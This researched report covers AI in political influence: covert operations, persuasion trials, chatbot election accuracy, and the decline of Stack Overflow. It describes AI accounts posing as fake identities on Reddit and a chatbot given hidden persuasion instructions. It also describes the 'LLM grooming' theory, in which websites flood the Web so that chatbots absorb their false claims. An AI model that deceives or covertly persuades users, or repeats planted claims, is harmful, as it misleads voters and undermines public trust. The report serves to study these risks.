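The Iranian operators had more success persuading editors than posting comments themselves. An editor who accepts an article supplies an audience and some credibility that a new account lacks. OpenAI's investigators were struck by how closely both operations resembled complex ones from before AI, with AI making "some of the workflows easier". *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) also describes AI being used behind the scenes, by Iranian state propagandists who drafted the doctrine for their influence campaigns with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. DiResta accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but regards their effect on public opinion as an open question.

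### AI comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich came closer to measuring an effect on opinion, using methods that most people involved later condemned. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members who change their minds give a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them, so the forum keeps a public record of apparent persuasion.

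The researchers did not tell the members or moderators about the experiment. Some of the researchers' accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers first used another language model to guess the original poster's age, gender and politics from that person's earlier posts. The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and they made it public in April 2025. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

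Their draft reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments did. If so, AI accounts can enter an established community and do well there, at least in a forum whose members have invited counterarguments. The comparison is rough because human comments on the forum include short remarks and late replies that nobody expected to win a delta, and the researchers didn't ask human writers to answer the same posts with the same effort. A delta also records only what someone was willing to say in public at the time, so the draft can't show whether the change of mind lasted. Controlled persuasion trials are better suited to testing that.

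The invented identities make the result harder to interpret. Readers reasonably treat it as evidence when someone says they survived the kind of crime under discussion, but here those claims were false. Part of the effect may have come from lying about who was speaking rather than from skill at argument. That would hardly matter to an operator, but it means that honestly labelled AI might be less persuasive.

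The experiment wasn't a swarm either, because the researchers chose the forum and the approach, and said they had read each comment before posting it. Its most worrying result may be that members didn't publicly say they suspected the accounts were automated, even though Change My View bans undisclosed AI and has experienced volunteers to enforce its rules.

### Are autonomous swarms already operating?

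*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) states that there is "currently no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. This deserves particular weight because Schroeder also led the *Science* article that warned about swarms, and Jonas Kunst worked on both.

Some researchers expect operations that combine people and AI to come first. People would supply strategy, local knowledge and access to platforms, while AI would translate, vary messages and help maintain false identities. The Russian operation in Latin America already looks much like this. The technology is advancing quickly, and experiments suggest that small language models on ordinary computers can cut the time and cost of writing political posts in the voice of an invented person. But Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues note that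 such models have not been tested in real coordinated campaigns.

Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked internal documents appear to show GoLaxy, a Chinese technology firm, using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Such documents are better evidence of what a company was planning or selling than of what it achieved.

The lack of evidence for swarms is partly due to limits on who can look for them. OpenAI can investigate what people do with ChatGPT, but not what they do with a model running on their own computers. X can see everything on its platform, but chose to publish only a few facts about the 200,000 accounts. An operator skilled enough to run an autonomous swarm would probably also avoid the services most likely to report it. Even so, a swarm that shifted opinion across a whole country would have to reach very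 many people, and would probably leave a clear trace. Smaller swarms could more easily have gone unnoticed.

There is also little research on effects. Pierri writes that researchers lack reliable methods for measuring the social impact of AI-generated disinformation campaigns. Farooq and de Vreese (2025), in *(Generative) AI and Disinformation*, cite a review which found that campaigns had repeatedly used networks of bots, but that their impact on political behaviour remained understudied. Eady's study is still unusual because it followed the same people from exposure to voting, but it examined accounts that human staff ran a decade ago.

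People tend to guess about bots when they lack good measurements. In October 2026 a rumour spread online that strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots. Believers thought they could see the effect among accounts that backed Germany's AfD, Britain's Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by the network-analysis company Graphika, reports no notable decline. This removes the supposed proof that the accounts were Russian, though it doesn't prove that all of them were genuine.

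Warnings about AI propaganda can make people trust real news less. Farooq and de Vreese describe an experiment in which Canadian adults watched a short video about how people use AI to make political disinformation. Afterwards they found both disinformation and real news less credible. In a Dutch experiment, negative news articles about the threat of AI disinformation reduced people's trust in journalism. A swarm of AI-run accounts could therefore weaken public debate without persuading anyone, and so could a widespread but mistaken belief that swarms are everywhere.

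The number of people AI-run accounts reach directly may also be a poor measure of their influence in countries where most people don't use social media. About 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the Internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that the people online include many journalists, politicians, teachers and religious leaders. If they mistake a manufactured consensus for public opinion, they may repeat it on the radio or in person to listeners who can't inspect the accounts behind it. A correction posted online might never reach those listeners.

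## How far can conversation with an AI change people's minds?

Controlled trials measure persuasion more directly than the Zurich experiment on Reddit did. Participants typically rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them either to chat with an AI that argues for the statement or to a control group that has no persuasive conversation. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference, in points, between the two groups' average final ratings.

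### Policies and candidates

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three such trials with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. After conversations of about nine minutes, people had moved an average of 9.4 points towards the AI's position. Those who had disagreed at the start moved 15.2 points. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

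Some participants read a 200-word message by the same AI instead of chatting with it. The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than the messages, which implies that the messages moved people about 7 points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages in the United States. The British result probably deserves more weight because more people took part, but both suggest that much of the effect doesn't depend on conversation.

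Conversation with an AI can shift opinions about candidates, though these might be harder to change than opinions about policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, with experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly paired each participant with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Three to five rounds of conversation shifted people's preferences by more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that even in the contest between Trump and Harris, the AI could move each candidate's supporters towards the other. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which most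 targets of a covert campaign would not.

### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. The researchers recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also tested ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament and professional canvassers. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

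| Persuader | Effect on opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It may have helped a little, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 debaters and laypeople had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

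Five to ten months later, most of the AI's effect had faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining effect is small but hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, since people would have had to stay polite for months.

### Conspiracy beliefs

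The same skill can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them evidence against it. A control group talked to the AI about something else. The conversation reduced belief in the theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. It also weakened belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered.

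*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the article. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. Their main analyses now cover 2,044 believers and still show a reduction of about 20%.

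Other experiments support the finding. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced it twice at Dartmouth College. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the method works even when people think they are talking to a human. The errors in the data therefore give little reason to doubt the main result.

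An AI can also make people more likely to believe a conspiracy theory. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 2,724 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. With OpenAI's usual safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. The results were similar with a version that lacked the safeguards. Participants rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory.

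After the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told everyone who had heard the argument that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. Their belief in the theory then fell below its starting level. The conditions were unusually favourable, because the correction came immediately, answered each false claim and reached everyone who had been misled.

### Why AI is persuasive

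The 2025 British trials varied several features of the AI. The table shows how much each change added to its effect.

| Change to the AI | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Using a March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of one from August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies | 2.3 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Training it with ten times as much computation | 1.6 |
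| Giving it information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably came from OpenAI's further training. The figure for choosing among drafts applies to openly available models. A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicted which draft would change the user's opinion most. Choosing drafts this way made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so an operator doesn't need the largest models.

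Personal information made the chatbot only slightly more persuasive, which is surprising given how much people worry about individually targeted propaganda. The information included users' reasons for their opinions and, in some versions, their age and politics. But any chatbot already responds to what the user types, so the 0.4-point gain reflects only the effect of the extra information.

The best explanation for these results is that AI persuades by making many specific factual claims. Instructing the AI to use facts worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the user's moral values. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The changes that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make it use more claims.

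The trial with debaters tested this more directly by limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed. Normally it replied almost instantly, with about 294 words per message, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits made people rate its arguments as much weaker and say they had learned less, but they had only about half as much effect on how well people felt understood.

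The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The coached debaters made four or five claims per conversation, yet they matched an AI that made 12. Slowing the AI also changed the length and pace of the conversation, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. Even if that number matters, Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether every claim adds to the effect, whether a longer list is more likely to include the one argument a person finds convincing, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

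### Persuasion and accuracy

An AI that makes more claims also tends to make less accurate ones. In the British trials, an automated fact-checker that the researchers had tested against professionals rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model and instructions made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

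The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and there's little sign that they make the AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. However, in the trial with debaters, participants' sense that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. A developer who trains an AI only to persuade could therefore make it less truthful without users noticing.

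Instructing an AI to be truthful can help. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its case for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 4.8 points instead of 11.9, while its case against one worked about as well as it did without the instruction. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really promote it, and sometimes ended up arguing against it as it listed the facts. In the rest, it could still mislead people with true statements, for example by leaving out context. Fact-checkers who examine one claim at a time will miss this. A dishonest operator also has no reason to include the instruction.

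In the election trials, the AI spread more inaccuracies for some sides than for others, even when researchers had told it to be truthful. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, quoted by Nature Asia (2025), attribute this to "imbalances in what the models 'know'".

### From opinions to actions

A campaign may care more about whether people sign, donate or vote than about what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using real petitions that people signed with their name and email address. Talking with an AI about the petition, rather than about a neutral topic, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

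The version of the AI that gave information about the issue changed opinions most but got the fewest signatures. The version that got the most signatures used a mixture of techniques, including asking people to plan when they would act. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. An operator could therefore have an effect by mobilising supporters, even if nobody changed their mind. However, the actions studied take little effort compared with voting or joining a protest.

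### When nobody has to listen

Researchers paid people to take part in these trials, and those who chatted with a persuasive AI had little reason to leave after one message. On a social network, people can scroll past a reply, block the account or read somebody else's answer to it.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much hidden persuasion by a chatbot changes people's views. They built a general-purpose chatbot for 3,160 American voters. For one group, it had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other voters used the chatbot without these instructions, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the eight weeks.

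The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to about 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote and could be due to chance. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points in such a vote.

One reason is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, although the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations. The mentions were also brief. Even among people who received at least one persuasive message because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

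Users seem to have noticed something, since they rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot argue more forcefully, but that would make the persuasion easier to detect. The experiment may understate what a company could do by retraining the model, because the researchers changed only its instructions.

An AI could be more or less persuasive on a social network than in a private chat. An AI-run account can start arguments unprompted, and many people can read a single exchange. But these trials measured only the effect on the person in the conversation, and an onlooker who reads two replies gets far less than nine minutes of argument tailored to their objections. Other people can also correct the AI in the same thread, or run a chatbot that argues the other side.

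### From one conversation to a population

A rough estimate of the effect on a whole population multiplies three numbers:

change in average opinion = effect of a conversation × share of people reached × share of the effect that lasts

The following example is about a campaign that tries to change opinions on one policy a month before a vote.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one full conversation | 10 points | Close to the 9.4-point average in the British trials |
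| Share of adults who have one | 5% | A guess, for illustration |
| Share of the effect left after a month | 40% | Within the range measured for GPT-4o |
| Response of people outside a trial | Same as paid participants | Probably too generous |
| Effect on people who weren't in a conversation | None | A simplification |
| Opposing campaign | None | A simplification |

The average opinion would move by 10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.2 points out of 100. If the vote were five to ten months away and only 15% of the effect lasted, as in the trial with debaters, the change would be 0.075 points. If an opposing campaign had an equally persuasive AI and reached another 4% of adults, the first estimate would fall from 0.2 points to 0.04.

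Points on an opinion scale don't convert directly into percentage points of the vote. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation moved people by about 12% of the scale's length and changed 21% of hypothetical votes. If the same ratio held here, which is another assumption, a shift of 0.2 points on the scale would mean about a third of a percentage point of the vote. That could decide a very close referendum, but few others.

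The field experiment tests this method. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive exchange by 51 percentage points. Multiplying this by the effect of the open conversation gives a predicted change of 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations, before allowing for any fading. The actual change was 0.034, less than a fifth of that. The method can greatly overestimate the effect if it counts a passing mention as a full conversation.

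Reaching 5% of adults with full conversations would also be difficult. In a country with 40 million adults, two million people would have to talk to the AI. At nine minutes each, they would spend a total of 300,000 hours in conversation. Software could supply the conversations cheaply, but the campaign would still have to find people willing to have them.

A more persuasive AI wouldn't remove that limit. The most persuasive setup in the British trials had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, which would raise the first estimate only from 0.2 to about 0.3. If the campaign reached 0.5% of adults instead of 5%, the first estimate would fall from 0.2 to 0.02.

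## What happens when people ask chatbots about public affairs?

A campaign has to find people willing to talk to its AI, but people with questions go to chatbots on their own. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who examined questions people had asked ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot. Between 5% and 18% of the questions were political. People asked for facts, such as the date of an election, much more often than for judgements, such as whom to vote for.

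Only 8% of US adults, still roughly 20 million people, said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election, according to Pew Research Center figures from October 2026 cited by Bode and Groome. General use is wider. An earlier Pew survey, reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), found that about half of American adults use chatbots and that 42% of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, search for information with them.

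The 8% probably leaves out many people who read AI answers without looking for them. Google's search results pages show AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a language model. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, puts their audience in the billions. Someone who types a candidate's name into Google may read an AI Overview without thinking of it as using a chatbot.

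### From a question to an answer

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether the town's tap water is safe. The model can't answer from its training alone, because its training data ends months before last night's rumour. A chatbot with web search therefore takes four steps:

1. The model turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns pages that match them.
3. The software selects some of these pages and adds passages from them to the model's input.
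4. The model writes a summary of the passages, usually with links.

A falsehood can enter at any of these steps. If the resident asks why the council hid the contamination, the model may search for a cover-up and never check whether there was any contamination.

The search engine may then return pages that make false claims. *SWARM* (2026) searched for twenty pro-Kremlin narratives on four major search engines in nine languages. Annotators labelled each of the 2,183 documents collected by whether it supported the narrative. The dataset is meant for testing software that detects pages supporting such narratives. Earlier researchers had mostly tested this kind of software in English or Russian.

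When a chatbot chooses which pages to use, ten copies of one false article can look like ten separate sources. The best report may also be missing, because reputable news sites disallow AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do.

Finally, the model can add something that none of the pages contains. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared Google's summaries with their sources, and Petrova reports that about one in nine claims had no support in the cited pages. This isn't the share of claims that are false, because an unsupported claim may be true and a cited page may be wrong.

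### Data voids

A data void is a subject on which little reliable information exists yet, so false claims dominate search results and chatbot answers. On most subjects, reliable pages outnumber or outrank the false ones. But the only pages that mention an hour-old rumour may be the ones spreading it. Journalists need time to check the rumour, and before it started they had no reason to write that the event it describes hadn't happened.

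In the 2010s, search engines returned Kremlin propaganda on subjects with little authoritative coverage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A chatbot can make this lack of coverage harder to notice. Someone looking at search results can see that there are only three obscure websites, but a chatbot's summary of them may read like any other answer. The article recommends that chatbots warn users when information is scarce or poorly sourced, as many search engines already do.

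### The Talarico video

In October 2026, James Talarico was the Democratic candidate for a US Senate seat in Texas. He had once taught English at a school in San Antonio. *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, reports that someone opened an X account in September under a real man's name and photo, then waited a month.

Early voting in Texas began on Monday 19 October. On Tuesday, the account posted a video in which a man claiming to be a former student falsely accused Talarico of abusing him. Shalev reports that fifteen bots shared it at once and that a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then picked it up. The video got more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

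On Wednesday morning, almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation when asked whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's AI Overview also repeated it and cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. The Council on Foreign Relations reported these results, which came from NewsGuard, a company that monitors false claims online.

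Evidence against the video appeared the same day. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), dated 21 October, reported that the real man whose name the account used had said he wasn't the person in the video. According to Shalev, the San Antonio police had no report of such a crime. Graphika attributed the video with high confidence to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that has posted fake whistleblower videos before. The group made a similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

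MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that other experts came to similar conclusions. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found that accounts sharing the recent material had shared Storm-1516's earlier videos. Hany Farid of Dartmouth College judged that AI had probably generated the Talarico video. The Russian embassy did not respond to the Associated Press, but has previously denied interfering in American elections. A week after the video appeared, copies were still online, some with hundreds of shares.

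The video was only a day old, so the models almost certainly hadn't learned the claim in training. The tools must have found it by searching or picked it up from the question. The AI Overview's irrelevant links fit the second explanation slightly better. Either way, even before anyone had published a rebuttal, the tools could have given a better answer by reporting that the accusation came from a single social media account and that no reliable source had confirmed it.

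In past elections, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sometimes helped to fill such gaps by publicly identifying some videos as Russian disinformation, but this time it didn't respond to the Associated Press. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, says in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that the federal government has withdrawn much of its support for sharing information about election threats. In September, Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterms, and Microsoft had warned that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete".

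The Council on Foreign Relations argues that chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post" and helped it reach a much broader audience. The first point is plausible. No published evidence supports the second, because only the companies know how many people asked their chatbots about Talarico that morning. The number could be small compared with the video's 850,000 views on X.

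### Does Russia feed falsehoods to chatbots on purpose?

Storm-1516 may have benefited from chatbots without trying to. Researchers more strongly suspect the Pravda network, a group of websites that pose as news outlets and spread pro-Kremlin claims, of doing so deliberately. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat, when it had just over 190 sites, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Decode39, an Italian news site, now puts the number at nearly 300.

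In March 2025, NewsGuard announced that the network had "infected" Western AI tools. According to a theory called LLM grooming, the network floods the Web with articles so that chatbots will absorb them in training or find them in searches, so it doesn't matter much whether any humans read them.

NewsGuard's evidence was an audit of ten chatbots, using questions based on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. One question, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", referred to Donald Trump's social network. The Daily Declaration (2025), an Australian website, reported that six chatbots accepted the claim that the Ukrainian president had banned it, and that one of them cited three articles as support.

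Other researchers tested the grooming theory later in 2025 by asking ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 about known Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites. The researchers found little evidence of grooming and thought data voids were a better explanation. The question about Truth Social fits their view, since few reliable outlets would have had reason to write about a ban that never happened.

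The two tests probably produced such different results because they used different questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its questions were worded as if the claim were true. This is a good way to find weaknesses but a poor guide to ordinary use. A low average can also hide a few subjects on which chatbots do very badly.

But data voids can't explain every case. In an earlier audit, from 2024, NewsGuard asked chatbots about a false story that Zelensky's family had bought a $5 million mansion in Egypt. Several cited an article from a fake news site, although The New York Times, Wired and others had already exposed the site as part of a Russian disinformation operation.

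Russian censorship may also affect chatbots without any campaign aimed at them. The developers of TildeOpen, a multilingual language model, say Russia suppresses content that contradicts the official account, so most Russian text on some subjects presents only the state's view. A model trained on that text could learn the state's view because it is so common, so the developers filtered their Russian-language training data with extra care.

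Grooming and data voids are also compatible explanations, because an operator who wants to influence chatbots would do best to publish where reliable pages are missing. There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes repeat the network's claims, but much weaker evidence that the network was built for that purpose or that they repeat the claims because it publishes so many articles. The cause matters because an AI company can block 300 known websites, but this won't help with a new claim that appears only on X.

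### How accurate are the answers?

Audits of chatbots report very different error rates, largely because they use different kinds of questions. NewsGuard's audits are among the harshest. In 2024 it gave each of ten chatbots 57 prompts about Russian disinformation. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports that 152 of the 570 answers contained a false narrative, 29 repeated one with a disclaimer and 389 contained no misinformation. The failure rate is 27% or 32%, depending on whether the answers with disclaimers count as failures.

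The Brennan Center got a much better result in tests between February and August 2026. Its researchers drew on the social media feeds of people who deny election results and gave six chatbots false claims about subjects such as rigged voting machines and noncitizen voting. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that none of the six endorsed the claims, even under pressure.

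The chatbots did make smaller mistakes. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker wouldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

These results are consistent with the Talarico case. People have made claims about voting machines for years, and officials, courts and journalists have published detailed answers, so a chatbot has plenty of reliable text to draw on, both from its training and from the Web. It can do well on a test like this and still give wrong answers about an accusation that is one day old.

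Chatbots were also poor at judging images. The Brennan Center's researchers used AI tools to create fakes, including a federal memo that reported millions of ineligible voters, and asked chatbots whether they were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, sometimes about images they had generated themselves. The researchers tried again after a California law began requiring companies to offer free detection tools, and the chatbots still failed. Chatbots are therefore not a reliable way for voters to check whether a suspicious picture is real.

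Most voters have more practical questions. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested chatbots and Google's AI Overviews with questions about when, where and how to vote, and who is eligible. Bode and Groome report that the answers were generally accurate about 92% to 95% of the time, though some models refused to answer. Accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese. The language also affected whether Google showed an AI Overview.

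A voter may need several correct answers. At an accuracy of 92% to 95%, and if errors are independent, the chance that three answers are all right is 78% to 86% (0.92³ to 0.95³). So 14% to 22% of voters who ask three questions would get at least one wrong answer. How much this matters depends on the mistake. A wrong closing time for a polling place could keep someone from voting, while a wrong detail about the ballot's design probably wouldn't.

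News questions seem harder for chatbots. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants* in October 2025. For the study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major accuracy problem in 20%.

The larger figure counts answers with missing or misleading sources even when the facts were right, so it isn't comparable with Greene's. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences, and companies have since replaced many of the models. But the journalists judged answers to the kinds of questions people ask about the news, which NewsGuard's audits mostly don't cover.

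### Grok as a public fact-checker

Grok also answers in public when somebody tags it in a thread on X. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. Users asked Grok to verify something in 17.8% of them and asked for other information in 36.6%. About 77% of the users tagged Grok only once, and its answers typically reached small audiences.

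The total number of requests is still large. Renault and others counted 1,555,275 English-language requests to Grok and a similar bot run by Perplexity for fact-checks between February and September 2025, according to *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026). Wack and Warren themselves collected 47,899 requests made to Grok in January and February 2026, and the median answer arrived in 59 seconds.

It is hard to say how often these answers are right. Renault's team hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok-3's verdict agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). These figures don't show that Grok is 57.9% accurate or as good as a professional, because they measure agreement, and Grok and the fact-checkers could all be wrong about the same post. xAI has also released newer models since.

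Wack and Warren instead compared a sample of Grok's verdicts with those of a Perplexity model. Where Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy, since two language models that search the same Web may make the same mistakes.

Readers often can't check the answers. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or searches, and 9.8% gave no evidence.

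Of the posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4% true. If its ratings are roughly right, the posts people doubt are about as likely to be true as false. Existing systems do little to help people who doubt accurate posts. Community Notes, X's scheme in which volunteers write and rate corrections, can display only notes that call a post misleading. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes supporting posts in the sample, and X displayed none of them.

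Community Notes was also much slower than Grok and covered fewer posts. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about had a visible note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. But notes appear directly under the post, and only after enough volunteers have rated them helpful. Grok's answers appear further down the thread and don't need anyone's approval.

Some people tag Grok without wanting an answer. Wack and Warren used Claude to classify the requests, and it judged that 24.4% were rhetorical or contained no question. Some users tagged Grok only to mock the person who had posted. Party loyalty may matter too. Renault's team found that users who asked Grok leaned Republican, while those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) therefore asks whether a correction works as well when it comes from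 a chatbot that people associate with the other side.

Wack and Warren couldn't observe whether anyone believed Grok's answers, which are much shorter than the conversations in the persuasion trials.

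## Does AI weaken the human communities it draws on?

When a chatbot explains a programming error or summarises an election law, it usually relies on text written by volunteers, such as Wikipedia articles or answers on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers. AI companies train language models on this text, and people take their questions to the models. If fewer people then visit the original sites, fewer will join and write, and future models will have less new text to learn from.

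Henner (2026) explains in *Wikipedia at 25* how Wikipedia turns readers into writers. A reader notices an error or a gap in an article, clicks "edit" and becomes a contributor. Readers also see the fundraising banners that bring in most of Wikipedia's money. Henner, who once chaired the board of the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, cites research in which people clicked through to a website 0.33% of the time from AI chatbots, compared with 8.6% from Google Search.

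But people might read a site less without writing less, or stop writing for some other reason. The evidence differs a lot between Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and Reddit.

### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow was already losing activity when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared the site with four that ChatGPT was less likely to affect: its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics forums. Relative to those sites, posting on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15.6% after the release, and by about 25% by the end of April 2023. The comparison controls for anything that affected all five sites but, as Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) point out in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, not for problems specific to Stack Overflow.

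The later fall is much larger. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied more than two million questions about 30 programming languages. By November 2025, the number of new questions was about 80% below the level projected from the two years before ChatGPT. Extending a two-year trend for three more years is risky, but only an enormous error could account for a gap of 80%. The languages with the most existing questions, which gave models the most to learn from, also tended to have the largest falls in new questions.

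A language model sorted a sample of the Python questions by difficulty. Before ChatGPT, 33% were basic and 53% intermediate. By the end of the period, 7% were basic, 35% intermediate and 54% advanced. The table combines these shares with the 80% fall to give a rough estimate of the kinds of questions that disappeared, assuming that the mix would otherwise have stayed the same and that the Python figures hold for the other languages.

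| Difficulty | Questions expected without AI | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33 | 1 |
| Intermediate | 53 | 7 |
| Advanced | 13 | 11 |

Advanced questions make up a much larger share than before because nearly all of the decline in questions was in basic and intermediate ones. The number of advanced questions probably hasn't grown.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

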